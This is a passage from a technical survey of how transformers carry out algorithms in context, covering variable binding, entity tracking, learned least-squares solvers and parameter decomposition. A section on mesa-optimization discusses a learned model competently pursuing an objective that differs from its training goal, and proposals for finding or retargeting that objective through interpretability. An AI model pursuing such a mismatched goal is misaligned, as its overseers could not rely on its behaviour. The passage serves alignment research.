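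Telling them apart would require following $W_t$ from one symbol to the next. Dai and colleagues could decode $W_t$ for the linear method, best in the early and late layers and worse in between. But their results also show why probes alone are not enough. In OLMo-2-1B, which does poorly on the task, a probe decoded the ideal estimate of the hidden state very well, yet replacing the whole activation vector failed to steer the prediction. For Qwen, too, the evidence comes from activations on these artificial sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues found weights that carry out the fitting in a single linear layer, but nobody has yet found such weights in a pretrained language model.

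## Variable binding: following a program written in the prompt

When a prompt spells out its program, the network has no rule to infer, but it still has to follow the text. Take a program of three assignments:

1. b = 8
2. q = b
3. z = q

The network should output 8 when the query is z. Variable binding links a name to a value so that the value can be retrieved later by name. An interpreter needs it because whoever writes the program chooses the names. z may be 8 in one prompt and 3 in the next, so the weights can only hold a general way of storing a value under a name and looking it up. In the notation $U(p, x)$, the assignments are the program $p$ and the queried letter is the input $x$.

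An induction head could find the earlier z and copy what the program assigned to it, but that gives q. The network could then reach 8 by working backwards from the query, looking up q and then b. It could also reach 8 by working forwards, fetching 8 when it reads line 2, storing it under q, and fetching it again for z on line 3.

### A model trained only on assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on 450,000 such programs to find out which method it would learn. Each program has 16 assignments and a query. An assignment gives a one-letter variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable. A chain of one to four assignments links the queried variable to its digit. The other assignments are distractors that form separate chains or branch off the relevant one. The model has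 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and 37.8 million weights in total.

The programs needed many distractors because, in early trials with simpler programs, models learned to answer without following the assignments, for instance by favouring the longest chain.

Accuracy rose in stages. For the first 800 training steps it stayed near 12 percent, about what guessing among ten digits would give. It then jumped to 56 percent, and from around step 14,000 it climbed again, to above 99.9 percent. Five more runs from other random starting weights went through the same stages. Another model, trained without a tenth of the variable–digit combinations, did about as well, so memorised pairs don't explain the result.

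At 56 percent, the model was mostly answering with the digit on the first line. This is often correct because a long chain needs enough lines below its starting digit, so it tends to start near the top.

### How the 8 reaches the answer

Wu and colleagues traced the final mechanism by patching in activations from a second program that differs only in the digit at the start of the chain, say b = 3 instead of b = 8. They looked for the places where this changed the answer to 3. In programs whose answer is not near the top, the value moved forwards along the chain, from the 8 on line 1 to the b on the right of line 2, then to the q on the right of line 3, then to the z in the query, and finally to the colon after it, where the model answers.

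| Right-hand token | Name stored with it | Value at first | After one lookup | After two lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in "b = 8" | b | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| b in "q = b" | q | none | 8 | 8 |
| q in "z = q" | z | none | none | 8 |

The table is idealised, but interventions support the idea that these tokens hold both names and values. The researchers found ten directions in the activations that encode the digit and 26 that encode the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92 percent of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87 percent of the time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes what seems to be the same layout in a code model. After "current = set()", one head copies the name "current" onto the value's token, and a later head finds that token when the name comes up again.

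Head 5 of layer 6 contributes most to the first lookup, and a head in layer 7 contributes some. Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 carry out the second and third lookups, and three in layer 11 move the value to the colon. The layer 8 head takes part in both the second and third lookups, as expected if the rule is simply to match the name and copy the value.

The tracing is less complete for long chains. With four assignments, the patching effect vanished after the second right-hand token, although the model still answered correctly. The model stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer wasn't on the first two lines, which one lookup per layer in layers 6 to 9 can't explain. However, if those programs had 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three other lines, and the model could always answer correctly by choosing the digit that starts the longest chain.

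Wu and colleagues also tried to read the values of all 26 variables from the activation at the end of each line. Their best probe got 31 percent of the assigned values right and recovered the complete table of values only 9 percent of the time. This is consistent with the model storing the values across the program's lines rather than keeping the whole table in a single vector.

### The shortcut that survived

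The model kept the first-line rule, though a similar rule for line 2 faded. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two assignments, the digit still moves almost directly from line 1 to the final colon in the earliest layers, without passing along the chain. Patching the colon at that depth worked more than 80 percent of the time throughout the rest of training. When the first-line rule would give the wrong answer, the general mechanism overrides it.

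The model's 99.9 percent test accuracy does not reveal a failure that appears when the programs change length. If the answer is on line 2 or later, the model handles programs of 2 to 25 lines. If it is on line 1, accuracy falls sharply below 14 lines and above 17. So the weights contain both a fairly general interpreter and a rule that depends on the format of the training data, and the prompt determines which one produces the answer.

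### Choosing where to intervene

These experiments are harder to design because the route a value takes through the network depends on the program. Every line takes four tokens, so the right-hand token of line $k$ is token $4k - 1$. If "q = b" is on line 5, the 8 passes through token 19, and if it is on line 12, through token 47. If an experimenter patched token 19 in every program, and the relevant line was equally likely to be any of the sixteen, an intervention that always works in the right place would seem to work about 6 percent of the time. The experimenter might then conclude that there was no mechanism.

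Wu and colleagues instead worked out the chain for each program and patched whichever token had a given role in it, such as the second right-hand token. Choosing positions this way risks finding only the algorithm one expected. They reduced this risk by first patching every token at every layer in an example program, and they included the final colon, where the shortcut appeared.

Automated searches for circuits often ignore position and add up each connection's importance over the whole prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that this causes two errors. A connection that strongly helps at one position and strongly hurts at another can get a total score near zero, and one with small effects everywhere can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name,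 preventing the cancellation changed 17 percent of the top-ranked 1 percent of connections, compared with 4 percent when using different samples of the data.

Their remedy is a schema, which labels spans of each prompt by role, such as the subject of the sentence, so that the search can compare spans with the same role. It assumes that the roles come in the same order in every prompt. In Wu and colleagues' programs the order varies, and the same line can be part of the chain for one query and a distractor for another, so the experimenter has to run the program before knowing which tokens to compare. Attribution graphs that treat attention patterns as constants, as *DifFRACT* (2026) does for an image generator, would show the 8 moving but not the match between names that determined where it went.

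### Three kinds of lookup in pretrained models

Wu and colleagues' model was trained only on assignments. Pretrained language models bind names to values in ordinary sentences, and they seem to do so partly by position. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters fill two containers with different drinks. In one story the right answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and in another it was tea, the first mentioned. When they copied the activation at the final colon from the tea story into the coffee story at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". At layers 34 to 52, the activation must have held something like "the first one", a pointer that later layers use to fetch the word.

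Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position alone explains little once the list is long. They designed pairs of prompts for which three kinds of lookup give different answers. One prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Patching the last token's activation from the second prompt into the first could have three results:

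- "Jam" if the activation means "the second pair" (positional).
- "Ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann" (lexical).
- "Pie" if it points directly to the word "pie" (reflexive).

All three kinds of lookup occurred. In lists of twenty groups, the positional lookup dominated at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2-2B's answers and often landed on a neighbouring group. The other two were more precise. The reflexive kind is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" The word "Tim" comes before "tea", so its activations can't contain anything about tea, and an earlier step has to find the pair and produce a pointer to "Tim". To check that this was a pointer and not the answer, the researchers patched in activations from a prompt whose answer, "cod", was absent from the original prompt. The model output "cod" only when they patched one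 layer later, after the lookup.

They then fitted a formula for the score of each group $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three lookups select, and a square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is a bell curve, wider in the middle of the list, and the other two weights also vary with position. The formula's probability distributions were 95 percent similar to Gemma-2-2B's, averaged over many patches. This figure is not the formula's accuracy at picking the right word. On the same scale, a purely positional account scores 44 percent and giving every group the same probability scores 50. The mixture appeared in nine models from three families on two tasks, and the researchers tested two of the models on all ten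 of their tasks.

An interpreter should look up variables by name. A model that also relies on their position in the list can confuse a variable with its neighbours, and the risk grows as the program gets longer.

### Chains in pretrained models

Pretrained models are poor at following chains of variable assignments. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave thirteen models programs that mixed together three chains like "K = apple, B = K, D = B", and asked for an immediate answer. The models reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Qwen3-8B chose the right word 83.5 percent of the time with three lines per chain and 41.5 percent with five, where guessing would give 33 percent.

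Qwen already has heads that can follow long chains, even though it usually fails to. Jin and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained a small extra transformation of the residual stream at layer 14, with 65,537 parameters. On two chains of 24 lines, accuracy rose from 15.5 to 99 percent. The transformation acts on each token separately, so the original heads must be moving information between lines. When they stopped each line from attending to the line it refers to in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on shorter chains dropped to about 50 percent, which is chance for two chains. Doing the same in layers 23 to 29 barely reduced accuracy.

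Qwen also uses a different method from Wu and colleagues' model. It passes information from line to line about which chain each line belongs to, and leaves the word "apple" where it is until a late layer copies it to the answer. With the addition, heads also begin to read several lines up the chain, as many as seven by layer 22, so the network can cover more than one line per layer.

The skill seems to come from pretraining. The same procedure, applied to saved copies of an OLMo model, let the model follow 10 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 24 lines after 336 billion, while the unmodified copies stayed below two. A model's weights can therefore hold much of an algorithm that doesn't show up in its ordinary answers. But each addition was trained for one task format, and accuracy on 16-line chains fell to 58 percent when there were three chains instead of two.

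### When a binding changes

Most programs also change their variables. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied a single swap. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. The evidence suggests that the models mostly keep the original bindings and, when asked about R, redirect the lookup to the place where S was bound. A transformer could instead write a new table of bindings at later tokens, but it can't go back and change the activations at "Box R contains the rabbit" the way an ordinary computer would overwrite its memory.

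In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random sets of heads. One group of these heads selects where to read. Oh and Demberg estimated how the group's queries and keys encode which pair they refer to, then shifted that signal towards another pair. If attention depends on a match between query and key, shifting either one should redirect it, and shifting both should have no net effect. The figures below are changes in the logarithm of the ratio of attention on the new pair to attention on the old one, so a change of 2.66 multiplies the ratio by about 14.

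| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as a matching rule predicts. In the Llama models only the keys matter much, so they represent the same behaviour differently. The evidence for this difference between the families comes mainly from the smaller Gemma model, because the effects in the larger one are weak. The method would also miss a signal in Llama's queries that isn't a simple direction.

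Models handle some other changes with cruder methods. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models gather the information they need in parallel at the end, instead of updating the boxes' contents step by step. When told to remove an object, a model marks that object as removed, whichever box the instruction names. It should therefore make mistakes when the instruction names the wrong box. If the hat is in Box 3 and the model is told to remove it from Box 0, nothing should change, but CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 percent of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 percent. CodeLlama-13B also ignored the order of instructions. When told to remove a peach from one box and then put it in another, it left the peach out 62 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

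### Beyond assignments

Following assignments is much simpler than following an arbitrary program. Wu and colleagues' language has no loops, branches or functions, and each line runs once. Xu and colleagues' MicroPy language has conditionals and procedures, but their network writes out every step. The models in this section answer in a single pass, so their number of layers limits how many dependent steps they can take.

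Branches and loops would also complicate the experiments. If a line sets q to b when a is 3 and to c otherwise, the line carries the 8 only for some values of a, so the experimenter has to work out the value of a before choosing where to patch. In a loop, the same line could carry a different value on each iteration, but a single forward pass has only one set of activations at that line's tokens.

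## Mesa-optimization: when the objective is in the context

A prompt can also state a goal, such as winning a game, and leave the network to find the steps. If the network does this by comparing possible moves, it is optimizing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a base optimizer, usually gradient descent, produces a model that is itself an optimizer. This model is called the mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta".

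"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The objective a model uses in its search is the mesa-objective, which can differ from the base objective used to select the model during training. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic", because it concerns what happens inside a system rather than what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer under this definition, because its designer did the searching.

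### Procedure, objective and context

Discussions of mesa-optimizers often conflate three claims: that the weights contain an optimization procedure, that the weights contain an objective, and that the objective is stated in or inferred from the prompt and exists only in activations.

A least-squares solver can fit $y = wx$ to two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 3, in several ways. One version tries several values of $w$, finds squared errors of 2 for $w = 1$, 1 for $w = 2$ and 0.2 for $w = 1.6$, and keeps the best. This is clearly an optimizer. A second version computes $(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 3)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 1.6$ directly. It compares no alternatives, so it doesn't meet the definition. A third uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and moves $w$ from 0 to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and so on. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, although this version calculates only the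 slope of the error, not the error itself. In all three, squared error is built into the procedure and only the examples come from outside.

A conventional chess program easily passes this test. It looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by how good they are for winning. The search and the objective are both in the code, and the only input is the board position, so someone would have to change the code to make the program play to lose.

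When a language model plays a game, changing "win" to "lose" in its prompt might be enough to change its objective. If the model compares moves by how well they serve the stated goal, its weights contain the search and its activations contain the objective. But it might instead recall what strong players do in similar positions. It would then behave as if it were trying to win, so winning would be what Hubinger and colleagues call its behavioral objective, but it would have no mesa-objective.

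| System | Procedure | Objective | Supplied by the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares solver | Built in | Built in (squared error) | Examples |
| Chess program | Built in | Built in (winning) | Position |
| Model told to win or lose, if it searches | In the weights | In the activations | Goal and position |

### A solver that training produced

The best evidence that training can produce an optimizer comes from work on least squares. Von Oswald's group had already found gradient descent in networks trained on regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues asked whether gradient descent also appears when a network learns only to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do.

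In the simplest sequences, each vector is computed from the previous one by the rule $s_{t+1} = W^* s_t$, plus some noise. $W^*$ is a random rotation, sometimes combined with a reflection, and every sequence has a new one, so the network can't store it in its weights. For example, if a sequence runs (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0), each step is a quarter turn anticlockwise and the next vector is (0,−1). If it runs (1,0), (0,−1), (−1,0), the turns are clockwise and the next vector is (0,1). The last vector is the same in both cases, so the network has to infer the rule from the earlier ones.

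The researchers proposed that the network does this in two steps. An early layer first binds each vector to the one before it, which turns the sequence into a set of inputs and targets. Later layers then look for a matrix $\Phi$ that makes

$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

small, and apply it to the current vector. $\Phi$ exists only in the activations.

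The evidence for binding is good. In trained seven-layer transformers, the first layer attends to the current and previous positions, and a linear probe on its output recovers the previous vector almost perfectly. The previous-token head in an induction circuit performs the same step. When the researchers hid part of each state, so that good prediction required a longer history, the layer carried information from further back.

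For the second step, the evidence from weights is clearest in a single layer of linear attention that receives vectors already bound in pairs. Its trained weights almost exactly match those of a layer built to take one gradient step. In six-layer linear networks, the trained matrices are so regular that 16 numbers per head can replace 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. Even with this short description of the weights, von Oswald and colleagues found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimization algorithm, and went back to probing activations.

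The probes recovered the next vector more accurately from each successive layer, but this would happen in any network that improves its prediction layer by layer. A second, more specific probe tests for the current vector multiplied by $(\sum_i s_i s_i^\top + I/\lambda)^{-1}$, the correction that ridge regression makes for overlapping inputs. Its accuracy also improves with depth. In a talk on the work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) called the probe plot he showed "cherry picked".

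Ordinary transformers with softmax attention gave similar probe results. The errors of three- and seven-layer networks also closely followed those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing, though different algorithms can have equal errors. In another test, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to copy its outputs. For vectors with enough dimensions, this made little difference except in the first layer. An induction head that retrieves the most similar earlier vector would need the softmax to select that vector, so the later layers probably don't work this way.

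### Reusing the solver for few-shot tasks

The researchers next tested the networks, which had been trained only on rotating vectors, on ordinary regression problems in the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$. The networks' errors fell as the prompt grew, so the solver works on a kind of task it was not trained for.

The network's first layer binds every neighbouring pair, so it correctly links $x_1$ to $y_1$ but also wrongly links $y_1$ to $x_2$, as if the second input were the answer to the first label. With $n$ examples there are $n - 1$ of these false pairs, and they make the error rise briefly before it falls. A plain least-squares program given the same overlapping pairs shows the same rise. When the researchers trained a separator token to go between examples, performance improved considerably. These results support the proposed mechanism more strongly than the network's successes alone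 would, because the mechanism predicts both a specific mistake and a way to reduce it.

### When training reaches the solver

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024, *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*) proved that, under certain conditions, training produces such a solver in one layer of linear attention. Their sequences also follow $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, but $W$ acts on each coordinate separately, without changing that coordinate's magnitude. If the coordinates of the first vector are independent and have mean zero, and the initial weights have a suitable diagonal form, training converges to a layer that performs exactly one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem.

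The resulting solver can be useless. On long sequences, its prediction for coordinate $j$ is roughly

$$c\,x_j^2 \times \text{the correct value},$$

where $x_j$ is that coordinate's starting value and $c$ is a number fixed in the weights. To be right, $c\,x_j^2$ would have to equal 1 in every sequence, but $x_j^2$ varies. When the starting values follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, training settles on $c = 1/(5\sigma^2)$, and since $x_j^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the prediction averages only a fifth of the correct value. It does work if every sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size.

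Zheng and colleagues also proved that if every sequence starts from the vector of all ones, the trained layer doesn't in general implement plain gradient descent. In simulations, it seemed to learn a preconditioned version instead. Whether training finds a particular optimizer therefore depends on details of the data, even in this very small model. The proofs don't cover softmax attention or deeper networks.

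### MesaNet, an optimizer by design

In the networks so far, researchers had to infer that an optimizer was present. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built one into the architecture. Each of their "Mesa layers" uses ridge regression, with penalty $\Lambda$, to fit a matrix $\Phi$ that maps the keys $k_i$ seen so far to their values $v_i$. Leaving out the gates that let the layer forget old data, its output for a query $q$ is

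$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^\top + \Lambda\Big)^{-1} q.$$

With the earlier examples as keys and values, the two sums are 8 and 5. If $\Lambda = 1$, the output for a query of 3 is $8/6 \times 3 = 4$. Linear attention lacks the second factor, here $1/6$, so it would return $8 \times 3 = 24$. The layer solves the equation with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate answer step by step. The layer can stop early when a sequence is easy. If it takes zero steps, it becomes ordinary gated linear attention.

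The researchers trained language models that used this layer and had up to a billion weights. The models predicted held-out text better than transformers and several other designs with the same overall structure, but transformers were better at recalling information from the context.

MesaNet's published equations give its optimization procedure and squared-error objective, so nobody has to search the weights for them. But the equations don't specify what the layer is fitting. Training sets the matrices that turn text into keys and values, and the text supplies the data, so $\Phi$ differs for every prompt. Knowing that a layer minimizes squared error also reveals very little about what the whole model will do, since each fit is one small step in predicting the next token.

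### Do these solvers deserve the name?

The group's earlier regression paper had concluded that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* records two opposite reactions. The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that these networks compute one particular function, which happens to be the gradient step for squared error. They cannot take the gradient of anything else, so they cannot be given a different objective. If that counts as optimizing, nostalgebraist argued, then so does every program, because one can always invent a function that the program's behavior maximizes.

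In the comments on the post, one person agreed that an optimizer should be able to take on new objectives but asked how easily it must do so to count as one. A circuit might switch between three measures of error depending on the prompt, or it might need a change to one weight to take on a new objective. Others thought the argument missed what matters for safety, because the worrying optimizers choose outputs for their effects on the world, and these networks only fit a model to data. Someone replied that ordinary gradient descent doesn't seek power either, yet everyone calls it an optimizer.

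Nostalgebraist is right that these solvers have a fixed objective, and a strict reading of "explicitly represented" would exclude them. But the charge that the description is empty goes too far for the 2023 networks. The least-squares account predicted the false pairs and the intermediate quantities that the probes found, whereas "it maximizes some function" predicts nothing. The results are modest evidence about danger. They remove one reason for doubt, that training would be unlikely to find any optimization algorithm, but they don't show whether it finds ones with goals in the world. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, and wrote that this needs more study.

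### A goal that the weights do not contain

Their main safety concern is a model that competently pursues the wrong objective. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors are red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that seeks red things would go to the wrong place. If the agent's objective is in its weights, someone who can read them could in principle find the mistake before anyone uses the agent.

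If the objective comes from the prompt, finding the search procedure in the weights doesn't reveal what the model will search for. With the same weights, the model would search for doors on one prompt and red objects on another. When the model has to infer the goal from examples, the red-door problem can arise again in every prompt, because three solved mazes with red doors fit both goals. If the model tends to infer the same goal across many prompts, that tendency comes from the weights, and interpreting the weights could reveal it.

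### Learning from rewards in the prompt

Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) is closer than line fitting to the goal-directed behavior that worries safety researchers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) told Llama 3 70B to maximize its reward in a small game. Going left or right led to an "Apple" or "Orange" state with no reward, and a second choice then earned a reward. Over 30 rounds, the first seven of which used random moves, the model often found the best strategy. The 8-billion-weight version did no better than chance.

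A standard method for such games, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q$ of the total future reward from each action and corrects it by the temporal-difference (TD) error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the estimate for going left is 2, and left gives no reward but leads to a state worth 5, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0 + 4.5 - 2 = 2.5$. The estimate for left should therefore go up, even though going left paid nothing.

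Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to look for the TD error inside the model. These networks re-express an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that matched best, in the 34th of 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Setting that feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner.

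The intervention is good evidence that the feature matters to the task, but the evidence that it represents a TD error is weaker. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only a third of the variation, and the researchers picked the feature because it correlated best. Their control was the feature with the lowest correlation, which may have been unimportant to the task. A second task, predicting the moves of a Q-learning agent on a grid, supports the result with four features that each correlated at 0.75 or more.

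Even a perfect match would not identify a goal. The researchers found similar signals when Llama predicted a random walk on a graph with no rewards, because the same kind of error can train predictions of which states come next. In the game, the prompt contained both the rewards and the instruction to maximize them. On the theoretical side, *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that weights that implement TD learning are optimal for a certain pretraining objective, but only among weights with a restricted pattern and for data from a fixed policy.

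### Redirecting a learned search

If a model contains a general search procedure, researchers could try to set its goal directly, as John Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). This would involve finding the search process and the model's internal concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends, then making that concept the target of the search. The method would prevent a mismatched mesa-objective, though people would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth doubts that it is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

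The plan assumes that the search can be given a new goal. The least-squares solvers can't be given one, because they always minimize squared error, whatever data they fit. In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that advanced models would work this way, because search is slow without shortcuts, and good shortcuts tend to suit one goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose rules for judging who is winning would be useless for keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend only on the environment. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance helps to find a route between any two points.

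Shah also asked what the mesa-objective would be if search were only a subroutine that the rest of the model calls with one subgoal after another. Wentworth proposed fixing the goal of the outermost call and letting the search set its own subgoals. That requires telling the outermost call apart from the others, but goals that arrive through the prompt all pass through the same weights. Someone would have to identify the main goal in the activations and overwrite it on each run, or change the weights so that the prompt no longer sets it. The new goal may also be hard to specify. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a model's concepts of what people care about could be very fuzzy, even if they exist.

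## Methods that read algorithms from the weights

To find a search procedure or a lookup rule in a network's weights, researchers first have to divide the weights into parts that do separate jobs. Attention heads and MLP layers are the obvious units, but a single step of an algorithm may involve twenty heads, and some of those heads may also take part in unrelated steps. Parameter decomposition looks for better units in trained networks. Other researchers train networks whose weights are easier to read, or translate the weights into code.

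### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

The simplest weight matrix has rank one, which means that it is the product $u v^\top$ of two vectors. Multiplying it by an activation $x$ gives $(v \cdot x)\,u$, so the matrix reads how far $x$ points along $v$ and writes that amount along $u$. Every matrix is a sum of such parts,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

but it is a sum in many different ways. For example, a layer that passes on a pair of numbers unchanged has the matrix

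$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

If one of the two numbers is always zero on real text, we need only one part to explain each input when we split into a top-left and a bottom-right part, but both parts when we split into halves.

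Bushnaq and colleagues use this difference to choose among splits. Their method, VPD, trains the parts to meet four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights, apart from a small leftover that the network should never need.
- Few parts matter on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, leaves the output about the same.
- Each part is simple. It has rank one, and a penalty discourages parts that matter on many inputs.

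A second network looks at the activations and gives every part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. VPD then multiplies the part by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is also between 0 and 1. A part with $g = 1$ always stays at full strength, while one with $g = 0$ can end up at any strength. Some of the values of $r$ are random. Others come from an adversary, a search for the values that damage the output most.

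If one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes all the "unimportant" parts together could discard them. Removing just one changes the logit by 2, so under the rule about combinations, VPD has to count both as important.

The finished parts belong to the weights and are the same for every prompt, but activations are needed to find them and to determine which ones matter on a given prompt. Predicting their importance also takes a large network. Based on its published dimensions, this network has about 400 million weights in its layers, six times as many as the whole language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

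### What the parts do in a small language model

That model has four layers and 67 million weights, and it learned from ordinary text. VPD had room for nearly 39,000 parts but split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000, of which about 205 matter at an average token. Runs with half to four times as much room all used 6,500 to 7,000 parts (by a slightly different count), which suggests that the number reflects something about the model rather than the room available. Transcoders, an alternative method that imitates each MLP layer with a wider and sparser one, used more units whenever they had room for more.

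The parts don't reproduce the model very accurately. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that mattered at each token, the result predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. When they kept all the parts and removed only the leftover, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training.

The most useful results concern attention, because methods that freeze the attention patterns can't explain where a head reads. Once the query and key matrices are sums of parts, so is the score that a head gives to position $s$ when it reads from position $t$:

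$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\;\big(u_c^\top R\, u_{c'}\big)\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_s).$$

Here $c$ runs over query parts and $c'$ over key parts, and $R$ is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The middle factor contains no activations. One can therefore calculate from the weights which pairs of parts attract each other, and at what distance. (The researchers took one thing from data, the usual sign of each part's activation.)

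In the second layer, one query part and one key part are active on nearly every token, and together they make heads attend strongly to recent tokens. The effect is largest in one head, but the pair acts in several, and removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it. Studying one head at a time would have revealed several partial previous-token heads but not the mechanism they share. The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which makes heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text.

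Another query part responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs, and pairs with a key part for the word "it". The pair detects phrases such as "it is", mostly in two heads. It also often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because the score is high whenever both parts are active, even if the words don't belong together.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced a case in which the model must use information from earlier in the prompt. After "< u , v" the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer carries information about "<" forward, which helps to trigger a query for an opening bracket in the third layer. Removing the third layer's attention output at that token cuts the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.08 to 0.28, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but has lost the information about which type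 it should be.

To test whether such knowledge is good enough to change the model, the researchers edited one part by hand. This part is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they replaced its write direction $u$ with the direction that raises the logit of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning the same matrix on 947 examples worked better than the hand edit. Fine-tuning on ten examples disturbed the neighbouring text less than the hand edit did, but text in general more. The researchers chose emoticons because the model has several parts devoted to them, so this is close to a best case.

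### From single inputs to the whole network

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that robustness to removal keeps separate explanations for every prompt from amounting to a lookup table. Suppose a network has the single weight 3 and computes $3x$. A useless decomposition could assign one part of size 3 to the input 1, another part of size 3 to the input 2, and a leftover of −3 to no input. The three add up to 3, as required, and each input's own part gives the right answer. But if both parts are switched on and the leftover is off, the network computes $6x$. The rule about combinations forbids this, because the part for 2 is supposed to make no difference on the input 1.

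In general, let $S_1$ be the parts that matter on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ the parts that matter on $x_2$. If the rule holds, then

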